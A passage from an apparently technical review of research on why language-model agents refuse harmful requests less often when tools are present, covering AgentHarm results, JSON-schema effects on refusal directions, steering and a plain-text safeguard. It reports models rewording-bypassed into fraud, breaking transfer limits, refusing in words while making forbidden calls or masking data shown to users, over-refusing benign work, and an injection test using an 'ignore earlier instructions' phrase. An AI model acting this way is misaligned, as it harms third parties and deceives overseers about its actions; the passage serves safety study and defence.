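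| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 69.5 | 22.8 | 45.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 99.0 | 61.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 93.5 | 37.4 | 78.0 |

In chat, the models refused between 23 and 61 per cent of benign requests, even excluding replies that mentioned only missing tools. Some of these refusals may reflect excessive caution, and others the lack of tools. Either way, a refusal rate near 95 per cent for harmful requests in chat overstates how well these models distinguish them from benign ones.

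A stricter check counts only the chat refusals that mention harm, while the last column still includes refusals for any reason. Even by this measure, seven of the eight models refused less often when ordered to act. The exception is Llama-3.1-70B, which rarely gives reasons.

A gentler check supposes that each model would refuse some share b of requests in chat whatever their content, and estimates b from the benign requests. If r is the refusal rate for harmful requests and h the rate due to harm alone, then

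r = b + (1 − b)h, so h = (r − b) / (1 − b).

For Ministral-3-8B, h is (0.725 − 0.228) / 0.772, or about 64 per cent. The correction reduces its fall in refusal from 27 points to 19, the largest change for any of the eight models, and reduces Gemma-4-12B's from 15.5 points to about 12. The calculation assumes that unrelated refusals are as common for harmful requests as for benign ones, which nobody has tested. But to explain falls of 40 points or more, the missing tools would have to affect harmful requests far more than benign ones.

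The same data weaken the finding that an agent prompt alone doesn't change how often models refuse harmful requests. When that prompt told Llama-3.1-70B to use tools that weren't there, its refusal of benign requests rose from 25 to 66 per cent, mostly without a stated reason. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 32 to 51 per cent. In these two models, a similar rise on harmful requests could have hidden a fall in refusals due to harm. The finding is more reliable for the other six.

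### What counts as refusing

The two sides of the comparison also used different scoring methods. Without tools, a judge model classified each reply as a refusal or not. With tools, a program checked whether the model had called one of the functions linked to the harmful task. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could contribute to the gap.

The judge was fairly reliable. A second judge model judged 40 replies from each tested model and agreed with the first on at least 88 per cent for five models, and on 80 and 73 per cent for the two Qwen models. It agreed on only 68 per cent for Ministral-3-8B, so that model's chat baseline is the least certain.

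The choice to count calls matters more, and it can bias the result in either direction. The program counts a reply that combines a written refusal with a call as compliance, which makes the fall in refusal look larger. It does not count a harmful written answer without a call, which makes the fall look smaller. This second problem is most serious under tool exposure, where the closing instruction asks for prose. The measured falls there would include only function calls that models made despite that instruction, so they could understate how much refusal weakened.

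Harmful answers can be common even when a model doesn't call a tool. Nawal and colleagues gave seven models a tool for fetching web pages and scored their replies both with and without a call. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8 per cent of harmful requests, so it would look very safe on a count of calls alone. But it gave a harmful answer from its own knowledge in 64.5 per cent of the remaining cases. Two of the models, both from the Llama family, never did this.

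Counting the first call as compliance is also a problem because the first step of a harmful task may be harmless. One AgentHarm request asks the assistant to book a hotel and tell clients where to collect drugs. Qwen3-32B refused it in chat, but with tools it searched for hotels, looked up the clients' addresses and emailed each of them about the handoff. It would have counted as complying even if it had stopped after the hotel search.

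Rodríguez and colleagues therefore reran the tasks over several turns, let each run finish, and counted those that ended in a refusal. The comparison covered the full set of harmful tasks, including those with hints. Refusal rates over several turns differed from first-reply rates by 6.3 points on average, and were higher in four models and lower in the other four. Whether a model refused a task in one setting predicted fairly well whether it refused in the other (correlation 0.82). The prompts and tool lists also differed, so this doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns, but it suggests that the first reply is usually a fair guide to whether a run ends in refusal.

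Llama-3.1-8B is again the exception. It refused 7.5 per cent of requests in a single turn and 31.6 per cent by the end of a longer run, which is still far below its refusal rate in chat. It was also bad at the tasks. Among runs in which it called a harmful function, it met every success criterion in only 5.9 per cent, compared with 59.4 per cent for Gemma-4-31B. Its fall in refusal, the largest in the experiment, therefore overstates how consistently it complied and how much harm it could do.

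### When the request is reworded as a tool operation

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, changes the wording of each request, which Rodríguez and colleagues kept fixed. In each of its 1,040 pairs of prompts, one prompt states a harmful aim directly and the other expresses it as a series of tool operations. With prompts that set the models up as agents, refusal fell from 85.2 to 45.0 per cent in gpt-oss-20b, from 76.9 to 46.3 per cent in DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7 to 69.9 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

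A judge model confirmed that nearly all the pairs had the same intent. But prompts with the same intent can differ in how obvious they make it, so refusal could have fallen partly because the harm was less explicit, as in the request about Dana's parking space. gpt-oss-20b was tested in both experiments, and its refusal fell by 40 points here but by only 20 in the experiment that left the wording alone. The extra 20 points are consistent with rewording adding to the effect, but they don't measure how much it adds, because the two experiments also used different requests and prompts.

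The results by type of harm also support that idea. Models complied with more than half of the reworded requests in operational categories such as fraud and discrimination, but still refused most requests for hate speech. Fraud can be broken into steps that each look like office work, but hateful text is still hateful as an argument in a function call. Likewise, the message to Dana is cruel in both a chat reply and the body field of an email tool. If unfamiliar formatting were the whole explanation, we would expect refusal to fall for hate speech too. However, developers may have trained models more heavily on hate speech, which could make that refusal harder to weaken.

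Yu and colleagues gave models identical prompts and policies with and without a bank-transfer tool. They ran 1,500 tests on Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, using five types of request. With the tool, Llama broke the transfer limit on 63 per cent of plain requests, 85 per cent of those where the prompt described the transfer as an internal adjustment, and 82 per cent of those that required some arithmetic first. Mistral never broke the limit on plain requests, but did so in 76 per cent of the "internal adjustment" cases.

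Surprisingly, Llama's violations fell to 12 per cent when the request described an emergency, well below the figure for plain requests. The results suggest that Llama broke the rule most often when nothing in the request drew attention to that rule. If tools simply made models more eager to help, we might expect an emergency to increase violations.

The comparison has the same weakness as the experiment on AgentHarm, but it is more serious here. In the text condition, Yu and colleagues counted advice that broke the policy, while in the tool condition they counted transfers. As Rodríguez and colleagues point out, the design also lacks a tool exposure condition.

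Yu and colleagues also separate attempted violations from completed ones. In the arithmetic cases, Llama attempted a violation 82 per cent of the time and completed one 41 per cent of the time. They conclude that safeguards which block bad transfers can hide how often a model tries to make them. The general point is sound, but these figures are weak evidence for it because half the tests with tools blocked violations by design. Even if the model behaved identically in both halves, it would complete only half the violations it attempted.

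### Refusing in words while making the call

An assistant can tell the employee that it won't send a cruel message to Dana and still send it. *AgentHarm* had already made such cases visible but didn't count them. As *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains, the benchmark records a refusal if one appears anywhere in a run, even after tool calls, and scores harm separately. If a model refuses in half its runs and completes the harmful task in half, these may be different runs or the same ones.

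Cartagena and Teixeira devised a measure for the overlap. For each run, let T be 1 if the model's final message refuses the request and reveals none of the private data planted in the test, and 0 otherwise. Let F be 1 if the model attempted at least one forbidden tool call. Then

GAP = T × F,

so GAP is 1 only when the model refuses in words and makes a forbidden call. The GAP rate is the average over all runs. The conditional rate, P(F = 1 | T = 1), is the share of written refusals that come with a forbidden call. If a model refuses in writing in 40 runs out of 100 and makes a forbidden call in 10 of those 40, its GAP rate is 10 per cent and its conditional rate is 25 per cent. A model that never refuses has a GAP rate of zero, so a low rate isn't a sign of safety.

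GAP compares a model's words with its actions within a single run. Rodríguez and colleagues describe it as a comparison of chat and tool versions of the same request, but every run includes tools. Gupta and colleagues do compare separate runs in chat and with tools.

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models of early 2026 in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. Each field had seven harmful scenarios, of which five used known jailbreak techniques and two were plain requests. The table shows the results as percentages of runs when the system prompt had no special safety wording.

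| Model | No forbidden call | Written refusal with a forbidden call (GAP) | Forbidden call, private data in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 21 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 4 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 4 | 42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 8 | 46 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 7 | 57 |

Most models complied openly much more often than they refused in writing while making a forbidden tool call. GPT-5.2 contradicted itself in this way the most. The share of written refusals that came with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0 per cent for Claude under a prompt that urged caution to 79.3 per cent (211 of 266) for GPT-5.2 under one that encouraged tool use. GPT-5.2 also sometimes masked a social security number in its reply while passing the real number to a tool.

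Claude's lead is hard to interpret because it made no tool calls in 74 per cent of runs, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time, and Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mainly avoids tools. But in four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data was forbidden, so not calling it was the right response. Excluding runs without calls therefore removes most of the runs in which a model refused properly. On harmless control tasks, the models made a forbidden call in only 3.8 per cent of runs overall, though DeepSeek did so in 14.2 per cent.

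A more serious problem for GAP is that its scoring uses the model's final message, written after all tool calls have finished. A model might therefore query a patient database, see the results and then decide not to share them, which would be a late refusal rather than a contradiction. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that the forbidden query is already a violation, since a real system would have carried it out. This is a good reason to worry about such runs, but it doesn't show that the model was refusing and complying at the same time.

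They hypothesize that models choose their words and their tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the words. This resembles the part of the distribution-shift explanation that concerns outputs. However, late refusals would produce many of the same results even if a single process chose both words and tool calls.

Nawal and colleagues provide better evidence on timing. They gave models plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and looked for a written refusal in the same turn as the tool call. The model had not yet seen the page it asked for, so it can't have refused because of what the tool returned. Overall, 33.6 per cent of calls came with a written refusal. The share was 46.6 per cent in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 43.2 in Qwen2.5-7B, 11.5 in Llama-3.1-8B and zero in Mistral-7B, which made very few calls.

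The tool in these tests only reads web pages, so a call does no direct damage and can be appropriate, such as when checking a page for harmful content. Models may be more likely to refuse in writing yet still make the call when it requests a page than when it makes a payment. The figures still give a rough idea of how much the scoring of calls affects the results on AgentHarm. If 11.5 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's calls there also came with a written refusal, those replies would account for about 10 points of the 84-point drop in its refusal rate.

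## Tool descriptions in JSON compared with the same descriptions in plain text

A list of tools tells the model what it can do, usually in JSON, which looks nothing like conversation. Rodríguez and colleagues found that listing tools lowers refusal even when the model has to answer in prose, but they presented every tool as a schema, so the cause could be either the information about the tools or its format. If distribution shift explains the drop, rewriting the same descriptions as ordinary text should restore some of the lost refusal. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats in open models and built a safeguard based on the result.

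### Adding the agent prompt one piece at a time

Pan and colleagues took 400 harmful requests from ToolSafety, a benchmark of tool-use scenarios with detailed tool specifications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each request into a benign one with as few changes as possible, and the researchers checked every pair by hand. They used 70 per cent of the pairs to estimate a direction from chat prompts and kept the other 120 pairs for testing. They call this the refusal direction, although it is the difference between harmful and benign requests.

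In Llama-3.1-8B, moving the same harmful requests from a chat prompt to a full agent prompt cut the refusal rate from 58 to 3 per cent. To find out which part of the agent prompt mattered, Pan and colleagues added a role description, instructions for using tools and the tool specifications one after another. At each step, they scored the test requests using the chat direction. The table gives the AUROC for each prompt.

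| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool schemas added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Plain chat, padded to the same length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

Adding the tool schemas to a prompt that already had the tool-use instructions lowered the AUROC by 0.099 on average, nearly three times as much as adding the instructions did. Pan and colleagues attribute a larger average fall of 0.136 to the tool specifications, but that figure compares plain chat with the complete agent prompt, so it includes the effect of the instructions. Because the schemas were always added last, the experiment doesn't measure their effect without the instructions.

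The padded prompt, lengthened with harmless role descriptions, tests whether any long prompt would have the same effect. Padding had little effect in Llama and Mistral, but in Qwen it lowered the AUROC by 0.034, almost a third of that model's total fall. Length therefore doesn't explain the result, though it may contribute to it in Qwen.

Llama's drop in AUROC from 0.927 to 0.740 also overstates how much harder it became to separate harmful from benign requests. When Pan and colleagues estimated a new direction from agent prompts and tested it on agent prompts, the AUROC was 0.834. About half of the drop therefore came from using a direction learned in chat on agent prompts, and the other half from the requests becoming harder to separate.

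### The same tool without the JSON

Pan and colleagues then converted each schema into plain text. The conversion removed the JSON punctuation, the standard field names, the nesting, the data types and the markers for required fields. It kept the tool's name, its arguments and what they mean. They illustrate it with a weather tool. Applied to a staff directory for the office assistant, the same conversion starts from a schema:

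```json
{
  "name": "find_colleague",
  "description": "Look up someone in the staff directory.",
  "parameters": {
    "surname": {"type": "string"},
    "office": {"type": "string"}
  }
}
```

After conversion it becomes:

```text
find_colleague(surname, office)
- Look up someone in the staff directory.
- surname: the colleague's family name
- office: the building where the colleague works
```

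They also did the reverse, keeping the JSON but replacing the words in names and descriptions with pronounceable nonsense of about the same length. The JSON still showed a tool with two text fields, but not what the tool was for.

| Tool specifications | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original schemas | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Flattened to plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
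| Schemas with nonsense words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Flattening raised the AUROC in all three models. It reversed nearly all of the drop caused by the schemas in Llama and about three quarters of it in Qwen. Mistral's score was slightly higher than without tools. Nonsense words made little difference. With 120 pairs, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the small changes in the last row could be chance. Qwen's gain from flattening is also less certain than Llama's, although the comparison is more precise than that standard error implies because every condition used the same requests.

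By this measure, most of the damage comes from the schema's format and little from its content. That supports the premise that tool contexts differ from chat in features that matter for refusal, but it doesn't identify which features matter, because flattening removes brackets, nesting, types and required-field markers together. The experiment's conversions may also have added a little information, since in the paper's weather example, as in the directory tool above, the plain version explains both arguments, while the schema gives only their names and types.

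*Multi-Axis Refusal Modulation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a preprint, gives some idea of which features matter. It tests Llama-3.1-8B on malicious inputs that use the same words in prose and in structured notation. Refusal was substantially lower in JSON, YAML, TOML and S-expressions than in prose, but not in XML. YAML can express structure through indentation alone, so brackets are probably not the whole cause. XML has nesting and named fields, so those features aren't enough to lower refusal by themselves.

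Pan and colleagues suggest that tool-use training teaches models to treat a schema as a signal to act. Unfamiliar format explains the preprint's result better than a learned habit of calling tools, because the preprint's inputs came without tools and few developers write tool specifications in TOML. But XML is rare in conversation too, so unfamiliarity alone would predict lower refusal for XML as well. The two experiments also put the structure in different places. In the preprint the malicious text itself is structured, whereas Pan and colleagues left the request in prose and changed only the description of the tools.

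A bigger gap is that Pan and colleagues don't report how often the agent refused when its own tools were described in plain text. The higher AUROC after flattening doesn't show that refusals increased, because a model could separate harmful from benign requests better and still call the tool for a harmful one. The simplest test of format would be to give the agent flattened descriptions, let it call the tools as usual, and count its refusals.

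### What JSON does to the activations

To trace the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B, Pan and colleagues ran each request with the schema and with the flattened text, and compared the activations at the last position before the reply. They call the average difference the Schema Direction:

R_c = mean over x in c of [h_schema(x) − h_text(x)],

where x is a request, c is either the harmful or the benign set, and h is the activation at a given layer. R_harmful is therefore the average movement of a harmful request's activation when plain text becomes JSON.

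In the toy model with two numbers per activation, the harm contrast pointed along (0.6, 0.8). Suppose a harmful request has the activation (5, 5) with flattened tools and (3, 3) with schemas. Its Schema Direction is (−2, −2), almost directly opposite the harm contrast, and its projection onto that contrast falls from 7.0 to 4.2. If a benign request moves from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5), its projection rises from 2.0 to 2.4. The gap between the two projections then shrinks from 5.0 to 1.8.

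Llama's later layers behaved in much the same way. The Schema Direction's cosine similarity with the chat harm contrast was negative at every layer for harmful requests, while for benign requests it was negative in the earlier layers and positive in the later ones. At the first token of the reply, JSON still lowered the projections of harmful requests towards those of benign ones.

This sounds like a second line of evidence, but it is partly the first one restated. Subtracting one Schema Direction from the other gives

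R_harmful − R_benign = r_schema − r_text,

where r_schema and r_text are the harm contrasts computed with each kind of tool description. If harmful requests move down the chat direction and benign ones move up it, the harm contrast along that direction must shrink, and a lower AUROC is what we would expect. The useful addition is that harmful requests lose part of their signal. If JSON had only raised the projections of benign requests, the gap would have narrowed without weakening the signal on harmful ones.

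Steering provides a more independent test. Pan and colleagues left the agent prompt in JSON and subtracted the harmful Schema Direction, scaled to length 1, at every step of generation:

h′ = h − α R̂_harmful.

They did this at the layer where the harm contrast best separated harmful from benign requests. If JSON lowers refusal by moving activations along this direction, moving them back should restore refusal.

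| Share of replies (%) | α = 0 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5.0 | 47.5 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmful tool call | 95.0 | 45.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Unusable output | 0.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 100.0 |

At strength 4, the model refused almost half the requests, and most of its other replies were still valid harmful calls. At strength 8, harmful calls nearly disappeared, but mainly because the model stopped producing usable output. The result at strength 4 is good evidence that the direction affects what Llama does. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which would fit a test on only 40 requests, so the size of the rise in refusals is uncertain. Pan and colleagues ran this test only on this 8-billion-parameter model, which had the largest fall in refusal in the AgentHarm experiment.

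It is less clear whether the direction represents a loss of harm information or only a tendency to call a tool. In *ASA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction of the second kind, without reference to harm, by subtracting the mean activation on prompts that needed no tool from the mean on prompts that did. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding this direction raised the probability of starting a call by about 5.5 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by the same amount. A random direction of equal length changed the probability by only 0.2 points.

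*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports a similarly simple effect in 12 models. Adding the difference between two tools' average activations switched which tool a model chose in 77 to 100 per cent of cases, and nearly all the effect came from the part of that difference that raises the score of the new tool's first token. Subtracting the Schema Direction might similarly work by lowering the score of a tool call. In the earlier example with three possible openings, reducing the call's score from 4 to 2 would raise refusal from 27 to 71 per cent without changing the model's assessment of how harmful the request is.

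Steering the model on benign requests could distinguish between these two readings. The model should keep calling tools for those requests if subtracting the direction restores recognition of harm, but should call them less often if subtracting it only discourages tool calls. Pan and colleagues don't report this test, or one with a random direction of the same length.

### Judging the request before the schema gets in the way

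SafeKeep, the safeguard that Pan and colleagues built, applies the format hypothesis. Before the agent acts, the model behind it reads the request, the agent's instructions and a flattened description of the tools, then answers YES or NO to whether carrying out the request would be unsafe. If the answer is NO, the request goes to the ordinary agent with its schemas unchanged. If the answer is YES, the software blocks the tools and starts the reply with a short apology, which the model continues.

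An extra safety check could help in any format, so Pan and colleagues compared SafeKeep with SafeJudge, a version that makes the same judgment while reading schemas. They tested both on 176 harmful requests from AgentHarm and 176 benign requests for similar tasks. The table gives the results as percentages. The benign figures are calculated from the published accuracy, assuming that a harmful request counts as handled correctly only if the model refuses it.

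| Model | Harmful refused, no safeguard | Harmful refused, judged on schemas | Harmful refused, judged on plain text | Benign handled correctly, judged on schemas | Benign handled correctly, judged on plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0 | 6.2 | 72.2 | 100 | 86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3 | 36.9 | 73.3 | 97 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.3 | 70.5 | 79.5 | 86 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.6 | 66.4 | 57.4 | 57 | 87 |

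On average, the models refused 70.6 per cent of harmful requests when they judged plain text and 45.0 per cent when they judged schemas. Both versions use the same model, request and procedure, so the difference can't come from asking the model to think about safety first. The comparison also covers two proprietary models, whose activations Pan and colleagues couldn't inspect.

The average depends heavily on Llama, which gained 66 points. Across the other three models, refusal rose from 57.9 to 70.1 per cent, and GPT-5.4 mini refused fewer harmful requests with plain text than with schemas. This seems to be partly because the schemas made it more likely to refuse any request, including benign ones. It handled only 57 per cent of benign requests correctly when it judged schemas, compared with 87 per cent on plain text and 94 per cent without a safeguard.

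All four models had higher overall accuracy with plain text, so schemas consistently make it harder for models to tell harmful requests from benign ones. Whether a model then refuses too little or too much varies. This agrees with the AUROC results but counts against the stronger claim that schema format generally pushes models away from refusing.

SafeKeep also changes the model's task. The agent has to choose between refusing and acting, but the judge only answers YES or NO to whether a request is harmful, and after a YES the software starts the agent's refusal. The comparison therefore tests how format affects judgments of harm, but not whether an agent would act on those judgments unaided. Pan and colleagues also don't report how often the judge answered with something other than YES or NO. Llama's judgments on schemas blocked almost nothing, and without that figure it is unclear whether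 the model considered those requests safe or failed to give a verdict.

Plain text also helped when the user's request was harmless and the attack was hidden in a tool output. Pan and colleagues tested this with InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 such cases, using a basic version and one where the planted text also includes an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. When judgments were based on schemas, attacks succeeded in an average of 19.1 per cent of valid outputs in the basic version and 22.2 per cent in the other. With plain text, the rates were 2.3 and 2.7 per cent. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini even without a safeguard, so the improvement comes entirely from the other three models.

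### Calling a tool because the request fits it

The request to email Dana supplies an address and a message, and the email tool has fields for both. Perhaps a model makes the call because the request matches the tool's fields, whether the tool is described in JSON or plain text. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) found a similar tendency with harmless requests and called it structural alignment bias.

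The study's dataset contains 5,050 cases in which the model's tools can't do what the user wants, so the right response is to make no call. In one, the user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, but the only tool checks Nintendo Switch games. The tool has two parameters, a game title and a region, and the request supplies a value for each. A case counts as an error if the model's most likely first token is the one that opens a tool call.

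Liu and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models and two tool-calling models built on Llama-3.1-8B. With a randomly chosen tool, error rates were at most 0.16 per cent. With a wrong tool whose parameters matched the request, they ranged from 10.5 to 41.9 per cent. Adding up to four more matching parameters raised the error rate in every model, to as much as 90.4 per cent. Instead swapping one parameter for another that the request didn't fill reduced errors by 58 per cent in Qwen3-8B and by 83 per cent in Watt-Tool-8B. A match between a tool's parameters and the request therefore makes models more likely to call the tool, and the effect grows with the number of matching parameters.

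Liu and colleagues traced the tendency to two sets of attention weights, which control how much one part of the prompt affects how the model processes another. One set helps the model check whether the tool serves the user's purpose, and the other helps it match details to parameters. Strengthening the first and weakening the second cut Qwen3-8B's error rate from 52 to 6 per cent on the cases with one added parameter. On ordinary tool tasks, accuracy fell from 71 to 67 per cent when the model needed one tool and rose from 62 to 66 per cent when it needed several.

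If matching slots can override a check on relevance, it might also override a check on harm. Liu and colleagues didn't test that, but the experiments by Pan and colleagues provide some evidence. The AUROC remained low with nonsense words, even though they leave the model little except the number and types of a tool's fields to match a request against. It recovered when the schemas were flattened, which preserves the fields and their meanings. Matching slots is therefore a poor explanation for why the harm contrast separates requests less well under schemas.

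The fit between tool and request could still help explain the calls. A model might recognise that the message to Dana is cruel and send it anyway because the email tool fits so well. In that case, the JSON format would lower refusal by weakening the harm signal, while fit would lower it by making a call more attractive. An experiment could vary both at once by pairing harmful requests with tools described in JSON or plain text, whose fields either match the request or don't. For the Dana request, the mismatched email tool might take a template number instead of a message body.

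The origin of the tendency also matters, because tool-use training is a competing explanation to distribution shift. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the tendency begins in pre-training or in later tool-use training. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* suggests that both may contribute. On a benchmark of function calls, the right tool could be read from base models' activations in 69 to 82 per cent of cases, but the models wrote the right call in only 2 to 10 per cent. A model may learn which tool fits during pre-training and learn to act on that knowledge in later training.

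### When the answer has to be JSON

Schemas also tell a model what its output should look like, so part of their effect might come from the format of the answer. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this for agents that take customers' orders, comparing models given only a prompt with the same models when a JSON schema constrained their output. The schema lowered the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B accepted unsafe orders from 13.3 to 8.3 per cent, and Gemma-2-2B's from 45.0 to 41.7 per cent. The rate barely changed in two larger models. Accepting an order that should be rejected is a different mistake from helping with fraud, so this is only weak evidence about refusal. Still, it gives no sign that requiring JSON makes models less careful.

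Stricter limits on the answer can have a large effect on refusal even without JSON or tools. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, one part of the prompt described a multiple-choice task and another demanded a single letter as the answer. Demanding a letter made a proxy for refusal collapse in Llama-3.1-8B, whether the demand came from the system or the user, but describing the task as multiple choice did not. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found a related pattern in older models, which tended to refuse harmless questions more often when the prompt left the form of the answer open. For example, when asked to judge whether a text was offensive, Llama-2-13B refused 74 per cent of the time under the least restrictive prompts.

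A model told to answer with one letter has no room to apologize, whereas a model with tools can usually still answer in prose. These results therefore apply most directly to prompts that order the model to make a call, and less to those that only list tools. None of these studies varies the syntax of the call itself. Rodríguez and colleagues tested models from families with different native formats, but those models also differ in size and training. A cleaner experiment would give one model a single plain-text description of the email tool and have it write the call as JSON in one condition and as a line of Python in the other. A difference in refusal between the two conditions would show that the output format itself matters.

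The lack of a way to decline may matter more than the notation. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that models refuse less when forced to choose between harmful options, and that adding an option to refuse restores much of the lost refusal in several of the more capable models. The same idea could be tested on the office assistant by listing a `decline_request` function, with one field for the reason, beside `send_email`. This would add more JSON to the prompt, so if unfamiliar input were the main cause of the lower refusal, the extra function should do little to restore it. If the model refused more often, part of the problem would be that the other schemas gave it no way to refuse in the format it was using.

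## Whether models still recognise harm when tools are present

When an office assistant sends the cruel message to Dana, the model may have failed to recognise that the message was harmful, or it may have recognised the harm and sent the message anyway. Both failures lower the refusal rate, so the rate alone can't distinguish them. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, points out that they call for opposite remedies. If the model no longer represents the harm, it needs more or better safety data. If it still does, the step that turns recognition into refusal needs repair.

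### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and a few tokens later, after the chat template's closing markers. At each position, they separately averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average each of the model's mistakes resembled.

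At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly resembled other harmful requests, but by the end of the template they resembled requests that the model answers. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The models had therefore usually represented harmfulness correctly, and the mistake appeared only in the last few tokens before the reply. When Zhao and colleagues removed these closing markers without changing the requests, refusal of harmful requests fell from 96 to 59 per cent in Llama 3 and from 98 to 81 per cent in Qwen2.

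To test whether the earlier signal represents harm, they added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not, so it had to report harm with a word that normally goes with agreement. Steering harmless requests along the harm direction, taken from the end of the request, pushed the answer towards "Certainly". Steering them along the refusal direction, taken from the end of the template, mostly left the answer at "No".

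*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found the same separation in OpenAI's gpt-oss, where the harm and refusal directions had a cosine of 0.16. The steering result was less robust. Steering along the harm direction changed 33 per cent of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but the Llama effect disappeared in a repeat that used a random direction of equal strength as a control. The evidence that models represent harm and refusal separately is therefore stronger than the evidence that the harm direction controls their judgment in every model.

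Zhao and colleagues also showed that adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates weakened the refusal signal, while many of the prompts still registered as harmful. Persuasive rewordings sometimes turned the harm signal itself negative. Adding tools could have either effect.

### Harmful requests remain distinguishable

Rodríguez and colleagues measured how well the eight models from their AgentHarm experiment recognised harm in plain chat and when ordered to act. They estimated one harm direction from chat prompts and another from tool prompts, and scored only requests they had left out of the estimate. The table gives the AUROCs, the cosine between the two directions, and the fall in refusal as a percentage of the refusal rate in chat.

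| Model | Chat direction, chat prompts | Chat direction, tool prompts | Tool direction, tool prompts | Cosine | Relative fall in refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.947 | 0.809 | 0.892 | 0.22 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.944 | 0.913 | 0.921 | 0.61 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.943 | 0.896 | 0.868 | 0.54 | 44.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.930 | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.47 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.937 | 0.894 | 0.887 | 0.26 | 31.9 |
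| Gemma-4-31B | 0.917 | 0.879 | 0.892 | 0.22 | 28.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.811 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.71 | 20.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.911 | 0.825 | 0.890 | 0.25 | 16.5 |

A direction learned entirely from chat still separated harmful from benign tool prompts, with AUROCs of 0.758 to 0.913. The drop in AUROC was small in most models and didn't track the fall in refusal. Qwen3-32B had the smallest drop in AUROC, 0.031, but the second-largest fall in refusal. Gemma-4-12B had the second-largest drop in AUROC and the smallest fall in refusal. Only Llama-3.1-8B had large drops in both.

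Measurement noise can't explain a cosine of 0.22 (an angle of about 77 degrees), because two halves of the data from the same setting gave directions with cosines of 0.94 to 0.99. The low cosines are still compatible with the high AUROCs, because a direction can point well away from the difference between two groups and still separate them. For example, if the average harmful and benign tool prompts lie 10 units apart, a cosine of 0.22 leaves a gap of 2.2 units along the chat direction. With bell-curve scores and a standard deviation of 1.8 in each group, the AUROC is still about 0.81. The chat direction picks up only a small part of the harm signal in tool prompts, but enough to rank most requests correctly.

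This result is harder to interpret because Rodríguez and colleagues read the activations just before the reply begins, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal. The harm and refusal contrasts nearly coincide there, with cosines 0.76 to 0.97 times the highest value that measurement noise would allow. The apparent recognition of harm might therefore be a tendency to refuse.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the signal reflects more than whether the model is about to refuse. With tools, the model refused about 10 per cent of harmful requests. If the projection reflected only the coming refusal, and the model refused no benign requests, the AUROC would be about 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The measured value was 0.892. A tendency to refuse that is usually too weak to produce a refusal could also explain that figure, so the result doesn't establish what the direction represents. It does show that the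 model still distinguishes harmful from benign requests internally, even though its behaviour hardly differs between them.

The contrast was even sharper in the privacy scenarios. Llama-3.1-8B almost always refused to disclose private information in chat and almost never refused when told to use a tool, yet the AUROC within the tool setting was 0.977. Separating harmful from benign requests was easier here, though, because the benign ones explicitly asked for an update containing no private information, and a direction could rely partly on that wording.

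### Different neurons behind the signal

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether the same parts of the network produce the harm signal in chat and tool settings, looking at four consecutive late layers. Each neuron in these layers adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. They projected that vector onto a harm direction estimated from chat and tool prompts together, and calculated how much more each neuron contributed on harmful requests than on benign ones.

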